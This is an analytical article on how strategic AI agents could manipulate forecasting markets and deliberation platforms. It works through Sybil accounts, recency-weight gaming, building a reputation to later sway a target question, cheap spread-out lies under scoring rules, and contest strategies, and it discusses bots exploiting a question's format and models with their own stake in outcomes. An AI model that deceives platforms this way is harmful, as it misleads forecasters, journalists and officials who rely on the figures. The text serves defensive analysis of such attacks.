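# Manipulation of crowd forecasting and deliberation platforms by strategic AI participants

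## Forecasting and deliberation platforms, and what changes when AI agents take part

A forecasting platform collects predictions about future events from many participants and combines them into one published figure, such as a 30% chance that a bill becomes law this year. An online deliberation platform combines participants' votes, ratings or comments into a ranking, a map of agreement or a joint statement. Both depend on an aggregator, a rule that turns many reports into one output, which can be as simple as an average or as complicated as a language model that drafts the joint statement. Anyone who knows roughly how the rule works has some power to shift the result by misreporting what they believe. People were trying this long before AI agents (programs that research, write and act through accounts with little supervision) began taking part.

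### The platforms

In the simplest design, participants submit their forecasts as numbers. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with thousands of members, they enter a probability for a precisely worded question. The site publishes a Community Prediction, which is the median of their forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. Administrators later declare the answer, and each forecaster receives a score. Members stake no money, though tournaments pay cash prizes for accuracy.

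Prediction markets derive a probability from trading instead. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Contracts on the two biggest sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, typically cost between 1 and 99 cents (Levy, 2026, *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races*). Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents on a contract that costs 60 cents, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Readers treat the price at which buyers and sellers balance as the crowd's probability. Kalshi operates under US federal regulation, Polymarket developed as a cryptocurrency-based market, and Manifold uses play money and lets users open markets on almost anything.

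Deliberation tools handle questions that no future outcome will settle. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers attach short explanatory notes to posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Polis shows participants short statements written by other participants and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. It then groups people by voting pattern to show which statements win support across the groups. In the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, a language model drafts several group statements from the members' written opinions, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the winner. The members then criticise that statement, and the model revises it.

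How a platform can respond to manipulation depends on whether it collects forecasts or opinions. Once an election is decided, a forecasting platform can see which forecasters were wrong and lower their scores or take their stakes. No later event reveals that a vote on Polis was false, so a deliberation platform has to look for dishonest input in patterns in the data, and it may miss it.

### Who relies on the output

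News organisations have become the most visible users. CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi in December 2025, and by July 2026 CNBC had published 58 articles that did little more than report a Kalshi price, according to Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*. One headline reported that traders expected two named candidates to reach the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but one of them did not. Forecasts often miss in this way, but the example shows how a price becomes a news story with no poll or reporter's judgement behind it. Zhang (2026), in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*, reported that CBS has since built Kalshi data into its election coverage while Kalshi sponsors the network.

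Researchers and officials also use these forecasts. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices on economic indicators with surveys and older market-based forecasts, and judged Kalshi's prices valuable to researchers and policymakers. Metaculus runs tournaments with nonprofits and government agencies. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, now publishes expert, Metaculus community and AI forecasts side by side, as in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

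Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). That total is a poor guide to how hard any one price is to move, because nearly half of it came from parlays (bets that several things will all happen), and a contract on a minor race may attract a tiny fraction of the trading that a football final does.

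### Who attacks, by what means, and for whom

Some attackers want money. A trader who profits by knowing more than others makes the price more accurate, so profit is a problem only when it comes from deceiving other traders or influencing the event. According to Levy, Kalshi disclosed in August 2026 that it had fined a North Carolina congressional candidate and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race. A ban on such trading makes sense even if she never meant to alter the result, because a candidate has information that other traders lack and can affect who wins.

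Others want to move the number because they have an outside stake, meaning they stand to gain from the platform's output apart from its rewards. For example, a campaign may need donors to see a close race. Such an attacker can accept trading losses or a ruined score as it would accept advertising costs, so the platform's penalties deter it only when they outweigh the stake. An attacker may also just want the public to stop trusting the platform, in which case it hardly matters which way the number moves. Before the 2026 US midterms, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) described fears that motivated actors would go to extremes to sway markets, and that voters who trusted the odds too much would baselessly blame fraud when results differed. The second outcome could occur without an attacker, though an attacker could exploit it.

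Attacks also differ in method. An attacker can file false reports, meaning probabilities, ratings or votes that it does not believe. It can persuade honest participants, who then submit the reports it wants. It can tamper with the outcome, or with the evidence that decides how a question resolves. It can also pose as many participants at once.

Computer scientists call this last method a Sybil attack, in which one actor takes part through many accounts that pass for separate participants. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with a diagnosis of multiple personalities. Suppose ten people put an event at 20% and the platform publishes the mean. One hostile account at 90% lifts the mean to about 26%. Ten such accounts, which could all belong to one person, lift it to 55%. In forecast pools, rating systems and opinion maps, each extra account works as an extra vote. In a market,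 influence depends on money, so ten accounts with $100 each push a price about as far as one account with $1,000, and using several accounts mainly hides who is trading.

An AI account usually has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Ordinarily the principal sets the aim and the agent supplies cheap labour. But an operator may tell an agent only to make money or climb a leaderboard, and the agent may discover that deception helps, without being asked to deceive. A model might also favour some outcomes on its own account. Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament included questions on whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, and the entrants included bots running on both companies' models. These are concrete cases where an AI system's own stake in the outcome is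 in question, though they are not evidence that any bot shaded its answer. Fines and suspensions can deter a principal, but they don't address a tendency inside a model that dozens of innocent operators share. Someone would have to test the model to find it.

### Honest AI participation

An account run by an AI program can be an honest participant. Honest participants report their best estimate, while strategic ones, human or machine, report whatever serves their aim, whether or not they believe it. (For a program, "belief" can mean the estimate it would give if the answer had no consequences.) Honest agents can improve a platform by adding research that no volunteer has time for, and a trading bot that looks for wrong prices will also trade against prices distorted by a manipulator.

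The line between sincere forecasting and manipulation is sometimes unclear. Metaculus found that on numeric questions whose answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers, producing a spiky curve that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Humans, who draw their curves by clicking on a screen, could not match it. Those forecasts were sincere, since a count of aircraft deliveries really is a whole number, but they earned points for exploiting the question's format, and Metaculus converted such questions when it found them. An agent that copies the crowd's current forecast is also sincere, but it adds no information. To prevent copying, Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots.

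Banning bots would not keep AI-generated forecasts off a platform either. Metaculus normally bars automated accounts from winning contest prizes, but it lets human entrants use AI tools as long as the final forecast is their own decision. A forecast submitted under a person's name may therefore be mostly a model's opinion.

### How well AI systems forecast now

Whether honest AI participation helps depends on skill, and the best running measure comes from FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tournaments on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In spring 2026, 111 outside bots and 65 of Metaculus's own entered (the same write-up also gives a total of 173). They forecast on 297 scored questions, of which ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their track record and clear reasoning, also answered 99. Metaculus picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the other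 questions, pooled their forecasts, pooled the professionals' forecasts, and compared the two teams. On a yes-or-no question the comparison is

score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it).

A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The last column below shows the exponentiated average, which gives a rough sense of scale.

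| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability on the true outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | about 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | about 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | about 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | about 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% lower |

The newest figure, for summer, comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 season. Individual rankings favour the humans somewhat more, but that edge is shrinking too. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of ten did in summer. There were also signs in spring that people and bots err differently. Metaculus found that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins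 were by larger margins. If that pattern holds, combining forecasts from both might well beat either group alone.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, points the same way, though its evidence is more disputed. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past record puts them among the best. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to bridge the gap. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that those humans had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, when discussion and updating are what make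 superforecasters good. The objection is fair for ForecastBench but has less force against FutureEval, where the professionals were forecasting live and could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

AI agents also compete openly against humans. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the firms involved, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 22, 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for humans. Much of their edge over an off-the-shelf chatbot comes from scaffolding, the surrounding program that plans searches and combines several drafts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus has estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but several people in the field think that figure is now too low.

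These results all come from agents built to be accurate. They are indirectly relevant to manipulation because an agent that can forecast like a professional can also build a professional's track record, then use that reputation to sway the forecast on the one question its principal cares about.

### What AI changes for an attacker

A false forecast costs less to produce than an honest one because it needs no research, only a number and perhaps a paragraph to go with it. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took an AI system five minutes, and most of that money buys research. Running many accounts is also fairly easy. Metaculus's 65 in-house bots, all on the same basic prompt, forecast on an average of 307 of the spring tournament's 327 questions. Metaculus did this openly, on its own site and for measurement, but it was still one operator running dozens of forecasting accounts for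 a season. The main remaining expense is getting accounts past whatever identity checks a platform applies.

Each of those accounts can also post reasons for its forecasts. The $8 forecast, on whether the rate of common colds will halve by 2040, came with a four-part argument and 212 cited sources. Moderators and readers have long taken a careful rationale as a sign that a real person put in the work. A language model can write a different, competent rationale for every false report, so that sign loses most of its value. These rationales may do more damage than the false forecasts themselves if they change what honest participants think, which persuasion experiments can test.

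AI agents can take part at any hour. The spring tournament opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes, a schedule no volunteer could keep. On prediction markets, AI traders can bet on hundreds of contracts a week. Constant attention helps manipulators, but it also helps honest agents, who can correct a distorted price overnight. It matters most on questions that few people follow, where a single account may produce most of the activity.

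The change that is easiest to overlook is that agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Crowds are accurate because individual errors partly cancel. If each of *n* forecasters has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging a hundred forecasters with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single forecaster's. With ρ = 0.5, it cuts the variance only to about half, the same as averaging two independent forecasters. Real bots' errors are likely to be correlated. Among outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, the ten best performers all used recent OpenAI models, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Wilson reported that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the −0.26 of the best ten. Weak bots account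 for some of that drop, so it doesn't cleanly measure shared error, but it does show that adding accounts does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate.

If many agents read the same news feeds and market prices, an attacker can mislead them together with a false story or a distorted price, without running any accounts on their platform. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It also points to a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system's explanation cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Neither case involved a manipulated price. But if current agents rely on markets as heavily, anyone who moves a price on Polymarket also moves the AI forecasts on other platforms, and a reader who compares the two will find that they agree.

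## Averages, medians and other robust ways to combine forecasts

Once a platform has collected its forecasts, it needs a rule for turning them into one number, and that rule limits what false reports can achieve. Four rules cover most of what platforms do. The mean adds the forecasts up and divides by how many there are. The median is the middle forecast when they stand in order. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest forecasts and averages the rest. The log-odds average converts each probability p into its log-odds,

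ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

averages those, and converts the result back into a probability. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99.9% is about 6.9, so a very confident forecast pulls much harder than it does in a plain mean. That makes sense in an honest crowd, because a careful forecaster needs far more evidence to say 99.9% than to say 90%. In a crowd with liars it is a weakness, since typing 99.9% costs nothing.

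### How far a minority can move the result

Statisticians compare rules for combining forecasts by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can push the result arbitrarily far. When the quantity is unbounded, such as a company's revenue, a single false report can do this to the mean if the number entered is large enough. Moving the median arbitrarily far takes half of all reports. A trimmed mean that drops 10% of reports from each end can be pushed arbitrarily far only if more than 10% of reports are false.

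Because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, a tenth of the accounts can still shift the mean forecast on a yes-or-no question, but by ten percentage points at most. The log-odds average has no such limit, because log-odds run to infinity. A single account that reports 100% forces the pooled forecast to 100%, whatever the others report. A platform that averages log-odds therefore has to cap how extreme a forecast can be.

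Suppose 90 honest forecasters give probabilities spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.40, and ten false accounts report 0.999. The last column of the table shows a heavier attack, with 40 false accounts and 60 honest forecasters whose probabilities cover the same range.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Honest forecasts only | 10 false in 100 | 40 false in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | one report, if the scale is unbounded | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
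| Median | half | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | just over 10% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Log-odds average | one report, if there is no cap | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The ten liars move the median by only about one point because they can shift the middle of the sorted forecasts by at most five places, from one honest forecast to another nearby. How extreme their reports are doesn't affect the median, but it greatly affects the log-odds average, which would have been 0.42 with false reports of 0.99 and 0.54 with false reports of 0.9999.

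An attacker can move a median without submitting extreme forecasts. Ten false reports of 0.41 move it exactly as far as ten of 0.999, provided the resulting median is below 0.41, and 0.41 looks like an ordinary opinion. A moderator who looks for outliers will therefore miss this attacker, though they will catch one who targets a mean. The median does keep the published figure within the range of honest forecasts until false accounts make up half of the total. But when honest forecasters disagree widely, an attacker can move the figure a long way without leaving that range.

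### Recency weights on Metaculus

Metaculus sensibly gives recent forecasts extra weight in its Community Prediction, because many people forecast once and never return, and their old forecasts would otherwise slow the figure's response to news. The site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (n), and gives forecast i a weight proportional to e^√i. The published figure is the weighted median, the forecast with half of the total weight on either side.

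An agent that updates constantly gains weight under this formula. In a crowd of 100, the newest forecast carries 5.4% of the total weight, against 1% in a plain median. Updating every minute can't raise one account's share above 5.4%, because only its latest forecast counts, but it keeps that forecast the most recent while the others age. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* explains that a member can resubmit the same number with one click, which makes the forecast count as recent without affecting the member's own score.

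The effect is much larger for a group of accounts. If the ten liars in the worked example are also the ten most recent forecasters, they hold 43% of the weight, and the weighted median moves to about 0.38, slightly further than the plain mean did. Thirteen such accounts in 100 would hold a majority of the weight and could set the weighted median to any value they liked. In a crowd of 1,000, a little over 4% of the accounts would be enough. Recency weighting works well against stale opinions, but it removes most of the median's robustness.

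These figures describe the worst moment, when all the false accounts have just updated and no honest forecaster has responded. Each honest update then moves the false accounts back one place in the order of recency. Metaculus also excludes declared bots from its aggregates by default, so the accounts would have to pass as human. But an agent that can do that can also watch the page and reaffirm its forecast whenever it loses its place, which few volunteers will do.

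### Extremizing

Some aggregators then push the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. There is a sound argument for this. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 30% prior chance of rain, the prior being the probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters see separate pieces of evidence, and each arrives at 50%. The average is 50%, but the right answer is 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of rain by 7/3, from 3:7 to 1:1, so both together multiply them by 7/3 twice, from 3:7 to 7:3.

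The example also shows that 50% is the wrong point to push forecasts away from. Doubling the log-odds of a 50% forecast leaves it at 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) therefore treats extremizing as moving the average away from the prior. Platforms often don't know the prior, so they use 50% instead.

Extremizing treats agreement as a sign of independent evidence, but false accounts can agree without having any evidence. Doubling the log-odds of the log-odds average in the worked example moves the honest pool from 0.30 to 0.15 and the pool with ten false accounts from 0.48 to 0.46, so the attackers' effect grows from 18 percentage points to 31. With twenty false accounts in 100, the average is already above 0.5, at 0.67, and extremizing moves it further in the attackers' direction, to 0.80. Extremizing a median is much safer, because the median contains little error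 to amplify.

Honest forecasters can cause the same problem if they share sources. Neyman compares their forecasts to a patient's medical tests. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a doctor who treats the results as independent will be far too confident.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out how much this uncertainty costs. They prove that extremizing beats plain averaging when the aggregator knows the prior and the experts' information overlaps in a well-behaved way. They also prove a limit. Suppose k experts receive signals, and the aggregator doesn't know whether the signals are all copies of one another or all independent. If they are copies, the average is already right and the correct factor is 1. If they are independent, the evidence adds up and the correct factor is k. Any fixed factor has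 to compromise, and the best compromise secures at most

4k ÷ (k + 1)²

of the improvement over the prior that a fully informed aggregator could achieve. That is 89% for two experts, 33% for ten and about 4% for a hundred. An aggregator that faces a hundred AI agents and can't tell whether they reason separately is in roughly this position.

Metaculus used to publish a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by track record. It also extremized the result, as *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best* describes.

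### Aggregation as a game against the worst case

Worked examples show how a rule behaves on one set of numbers. For guarantees that hold more widely, *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) models aggregation as a game. The aggregator chooses a rule, and then an imaginary opponent chooses the information structure, meaning the prior and the full statistical relationship between the event and what each expert sees. The experts honestly report the correct probability given their own evidence, and the aggregator sees only those probabilities.

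The aggregator's loss is its squared error, and its regret is the extra loss compared with a forecaster who sees every expert's evidence and understands how it fits together. Regret equals the expected squared distance between the two forecasts. The aim is a rule whose regret stays low whatever structure the opponent picks. A rule that ignores the experts and always answers 50% has a regret of at most 0.25.

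With no restriction on the information structure, no rule for combining forecasts beats 0.25, even with two experts. For example, suppose each expert sees the result of a different fair coin flip, and the event is that the coins match. Each expert honestly reports 50%. Together they know the answer for certain, but no rule can recover it from two reports of 50%.

Restrictions make the problem manageable. Arieli and colleagues study the case where one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the aggregator can't tell which is which. The mean has a regret of 0.0625 here, which occurs when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer and says 0% or 100%, so that the mean is 25% or 75%. Following the more extreme forecast is worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714. The best possible rule weights each forecast by a measure of its precision and has a regret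 of 0.0225. When the two experts have independent evidence, a rule that estimates the prior from the average of the forecasts has a regret of 0.0260. An algorithm by Guo, Hartline and colleagues later reduced this to 0.0226, almost exactly the theoretical minimum.

As the number of experts with independent evidence grows, the best guaranteed regret rises back towards 0.25, because an all-knowing forecaster becomes nearly certain of the truth while the aggregator, without the prior, may be unable to tell which way the crowd's evidence points. The theorem concerns the worst-case information structure and a first encounter with unknown experts, so it doesn't show that real crowds are useless. A base rate is very useful to an aggregator, which could combine the forecasts perfectly in this setting if it knew the prior.

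Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, remove one more piece of knowledge. Earlier models assumed that perfect evidence would settle the question, so that the underlying probability was either 0 or 1. In weather or elections even perfect evidence might only reveal that the chance is 20% or 85%, and Chen and colleagues let those two values be unknown along with the prior. For two experts with independent evidence they propose a simple rule:

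log-odds of the answer = 0.585 × (log-odds of forecast 1 + log-odds of forecast 2).

A weight of 0.5 on each forecast would give the ordinary log-odds average, so this rule extremizes mildly. Its worst-case regret, found by numerical search, is 0.0255, and no rule can do better than 0.0234. The mean has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, and the earlier rules tested are all near 0.03. The weight is well below 1 because both forecasts already include the prior. If the prior is 80% and both experts say 89%, adding their log-odds in full gives 98.5%, but the correct answer is 94.1%.

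In this literature, "robust" means robust to unknown evidence, and all the experts are assumed to be honest. The rule that does well under that assumption would be a poor choice against a liar. If an honest expert reports 30% and a dishonest one reports 99.9%, the rule returns about 97%, while the much-criticised mean returns 65%.

### When some of the experts lie

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) adds dishonest experts to the problem. In its main model, each of n experts gives a one-word report, "high" or "low", on whether an event will happen. The truthful experts all have the same known accuracy, but their errors may be correlated in any way. Up to k experts are adversaries, which the model makes as strong as possible by letting them know the true answer, see the other reports and coordinate. The benchmark is an ideal aggregator that uses only the truthful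 reports and accounts for exactly how they are related.

If the loss is the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is the trimmed mean. The aggregator drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. With five judges, one of whom may have taken a bribe, two "high" reports out of five give 1/3, three give 2/3, and four or five give 1. People have used trimming on judges' scores for a long time because it seemed sensible, and this theorem gives it a justification. The worst-case regret comes to

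e × (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − 2γ),

where e is the chance that a single truthful expert is wrong and γ is the share of adversaries. The number of experts doesn't appear. A crowd of 10,000 with 10% liars has the same guarantee as a crowd of 100 with 10% liars, so a platform gets no safety from growth if false accounts grow at the same pace.

Suppose the event has a 50% chance beforehand and truthful experts are right 80% of the time. With no adversaries, the regret is 0.20, because the truthful experts' errors may follow a pattern that only the all-knowing benchmark can correct for. The regret rises to 0.225 with 10% adversaries and 0.35 with 30%. At 37.5% it reaches 0.50, which is as bad as guessing, and beyond that point the best rule ignores the reports and always gives the same answer. If truthful experts are right only 60% of the time, the regret reaches 0.50 at about 17% adversaries. An honest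 majority is therefore not enough to keep a system safe, though it is often claimed to be. On hard questions, where honest people are barely better than chance, a fairly small minority can make the pooled forecast no better than guessing.

With squared loss, which suits probability forecasts better, the best rule has a similar shape but gives less extreme forecasts. The forecast stays at a minimum until more than k experts say "high", then rises in a straight line to a maximum, which it reaches once n − k do. For the 80%-accurate experts with 10% adversaries, the minimum is 22.5% and the maximum is 77.5%, so the aggregator would publish 77.5% even if all 100 experts said "high". As the share of adversaries grows, the minimum and maximum converge, meeting at 50% when the share reaches 37.5%. The aggregator also needs more information to use this rule. If it doesn't know the prior and the experts'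 accuracy, it can do no better than answer 50% every time.

Both rules need k, which no platform knows. Guo and Kong show that under absolute loss the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the estimate of k, so a reasonable estimate is good enough. They also trained 100 image classifiers on different samples of the same data, added adversarial ones, and pooled the answers. When the adversaries always opposed the majority, the mean quickly became less accurate as their number rose, and the squared-loss rule did best. A simple majority vote came close to it, mainly because each classifier was accurate on its own. When a few adversaries answered at random, the plain mean beat the robust rule, which guarded against more manipulation than there was.

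Aggregation is much more vulnerable to adversaries when experts report probabilities, as they do on real forecasting platforms. Suppose one expert knows the answer and reports 100%, the other honest experts know nothing and report 50%, and a single adversary reports 0%. If the truth were the opposite, the informed expert would report 0% and the adversary 100%, so the aggregator would receive the same list of numbers. Its best answer is therefore 50%, which gives a regret of 0.25. One adversary is enough to cancel out the informed expert's report, however many honest experts there are. For a question with m possible outcomes, m − 1 adversaries are enough.

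The proof relies on an extreme case in which one person holds all the information, and most questions are not like that. Guo and Kong's more general result is a better guide. It shows that the harm k adversaries can do depends on how far k experts could move the ideal forecast. A few liars can therefore do little when the evidence is widely spread, as with a well-polled election, but they can do more when only a few insiders hold it, because they can imitate those insiders.

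### The informed minority

The forecasts in the worked example could also come from an honest crowd. Ninety people rely on general knowledge, and their forecasts spread between 0.20 and 0.40. The other ten have read a court filing that practically settles the matter, and they report 0.999. The median is still 0.31, but now it is badly wrong. The log-odds average of 0.48 is closer to the truth, and a trimmed mean discards the ten best-informed forecasts.

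No formula applied to the forecasts alone can distinguish a confident minority that is informed from one that is dishonest. The platform also needs a safeguard, such as payments for accuracy or weights based on track records, that makes it harder to pose as an insider. Without one, choosing between a median and a log-odds average means guessing whether confident minorities on the platform are more often informed or dishonest. The median seems the better choice when somebody has a large outside stake in the question, but it probably wastes information on an obscure technical question that nobody would bother to attack.

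Once false accounts make up half of the total, no rule that treats all accounts alike can identify the honest half, because an adversary can match each honest report with its opposite. The median's high breakdown point therefore protects a forecast only if the platform limits how many accounts one actor can run, so that false accounts stay below half.

### Shared errors with no attacker

All these rules count accounts, and they work well when each account adds some evidence of its own. Even honest AI agents can break that assumption. Suppose that 60 of 100 accounts run on the same model, which misreads the question, and all report 0.80. The other 40 belong to people whose forecasts range from 0.20 to 0.40. The median is then 0.80, because the shared mistake affects enough accounts to pass the breakdown point, just as 60 Sybil accounts would.

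Bots can make a pooled forecast less accurate even when each bot is as accurate as each person. Suppose 80 such bots join 20 people whose errors are independent, and the bots' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with the people's. If each forecaster's error variance is σ², the mean of the 20 people has a variance of 0.05σ², while the mean of all 100 forecasters has a variance of about 0.33σ², more than six times as high. The variance rises because the bots get 80% of the weight, although together they are only as informative as slightly fewer than two independent forecasters. The bots can still improve the forecast if the platform averages them separately first and gives that average about 9% of the total weight. The variance then falls to 0.046σ², slightly lower than for the people alone.

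There is only suggestive evidence on how strongly real agents' errors correlate. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers used a frontier model, and that the successful ones drew on a short list of news and search services. It also describes a recurrent fault in which bots mistake an open question for one already decided and submit near-certain forecasts. Such forecasts would distort a log-odds average in the same way as the ten false accounts at 0.999.

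Bot makers have found partial remedies for their own systems. Some add a model because its errors differ from the others', even if it isn't the strongest. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners capped how extreme a forecast could be. Asking one model to answer as several different personalities brought little or no improvement in two small Metaculus tests, as one would expect if the personalities share the model's blind spots.

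Pooling accounts as a group is harder for a platform than for a bot maker, because the platform must first find out which accounts belong together. Declared bots could state their model, but a person who copies a chatbot's answer into the forecast box usually won't, so the Community Prediction counts that forecast as one more independent human opinion.

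## Scoring rules, contests and reputation weights

Robust averages limit the effect of false reports. A platform can also discourage false reports, either by paying forecasters for accuracy or by giving more weight to those who were accurate before. Both approaches rely on a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief.

### What a lie costs

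The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is the standard example. A forecaster who reports a probability r on a yes-or-no question earns

1 − (r − x)²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p but reports p + d. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p − d)². Otherwise the penalty is (p + d)². The expected penalty is therefore

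p(1 − p − d)² + (1 − p)(p + d)² = p(1 − p) + d².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for lying, which is zero only when d is zero, so the single best report is the forecaster's true belief.

Squaring makes small lies nearly free. If a platform pays $100 per unit of score, a forecaster who misses its belief by five percentage points loses 25 cents on average, and one who misses it by fifty points loses $25. An outside stake easily outweighs the smaller sum. Say the forecaster gains v dollars per unit of movement in the published figure, its report has weight w in the mean, and the platform pays a dollars per unit of score. Lying by d brings in v·w·d and costs a·d², and the difference is largest at

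d = v·w ÷ 2a.

A forecaster who gains anything from moving the crowd's forecast does best to lie at least a little. For example, a forecaster with one vote in a hundred who gains $10 for each percentage point the forecast moves does best to lie by five points. Doubling the platform's payment for accuracy halves the optimal lie, but no payment eliminates it.

The logarithmic score, which gives ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, is also proper and penalizes extreme reports much more heavily than the quadratic score. For someone who believes 30%, reporting 99.9% lowers the expected score about seven times as much as reporting 80%, compared with about twice as much under the quadratic score. The logarithmic score therefore suits a platform that averages log-odds, where extreme reports do the most damage. But its penalty has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to use for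 cash payments.

### Spreading the lie over many accounts

Now let one operator control m of the n accounts whose mean the platform publishes. To shift the mean by S, each of these accounts has to miss its belief by S·n/m. Each loses a times the square of that amount, so the total cost is

a × S² × n² ÷ m.

More accounts make the attack cheaper, because many slightly false forecasts cost less in total than a few very false ones. The table shows the cost of a five-point shift when a unit of score is worth $100. In the middle columns, the total stays at 100 accounts, so each false account replaces an honest one. In the last column, the false accounts are added to 90 honest ones, so the total grows.

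| False accounts | Size of each lie (100 accounts in all) | Cost (100 accounts in all) | Cost (added to 90 honest accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 points | $250 | $250 |
| 25 | 20 points | $100 | $132 |
| 50 | 10 points | $50 | $98 |
| 90 | 5.6 points | $28 | $90 |

The formula depends heavily on the total number of accounts being fixed. If the operator instead adds accounts to an honest crowd of fixed size, the cost falls until false accounts equal honest ones, then slowly rises because each new account also dilutes the others. The formula also assumes a plain mean, quadratic payments, free accounts and honest forecasters who don't react. False forecasts must also stay between 0% and 100%. An operator who believes the probability is 30% can overstate it by at most 70 points, so it needs at least eight accounts to raise the mean of 100 forecasts by five points.

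These costs are forgone earnings, so the operator may never lose money. Under this rule, an operator who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening expects to earn $79 from an account that reports honestly and $54 from one that misreports by 50 percentage points. Ten accounts misreporting by that much would collect about $540 from the platform they are attacking. Paying each account for its score relative to the others removes this subsidy, because the average account then earns nothing.

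### Contests with one winner

Most platforms rank forecasters and give prizes to the top few rather than paying everyone by score, which changes what a forecaster should report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

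Andrew Landgraf won the data-science site Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Such an entry can differ a lot from his best estimate of the games.

Extra accounts help an operator even more in a contest than they do in shifting an average forecast. On a single yes-or-no question, an operator can guarantee a perfect score by reporting 0% from one account and 100% from another. Doing the same across ten questions would take 1,024 accounts, one for each possible set of answers. The operator wins the prize and also gains an account whose record looks like a brilliant forecaster's.

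Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can make honesty strictly best. A contest has only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some lies must leave the result unchanged. Their remedy is a lottery called ELF. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others),

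where the scores come from a proper rule and lie between 0 and 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so the only way to raise its chance of winning is to raise its own expected score. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win with probability 0.505 by being honest and 0.494 by reporting 95%.

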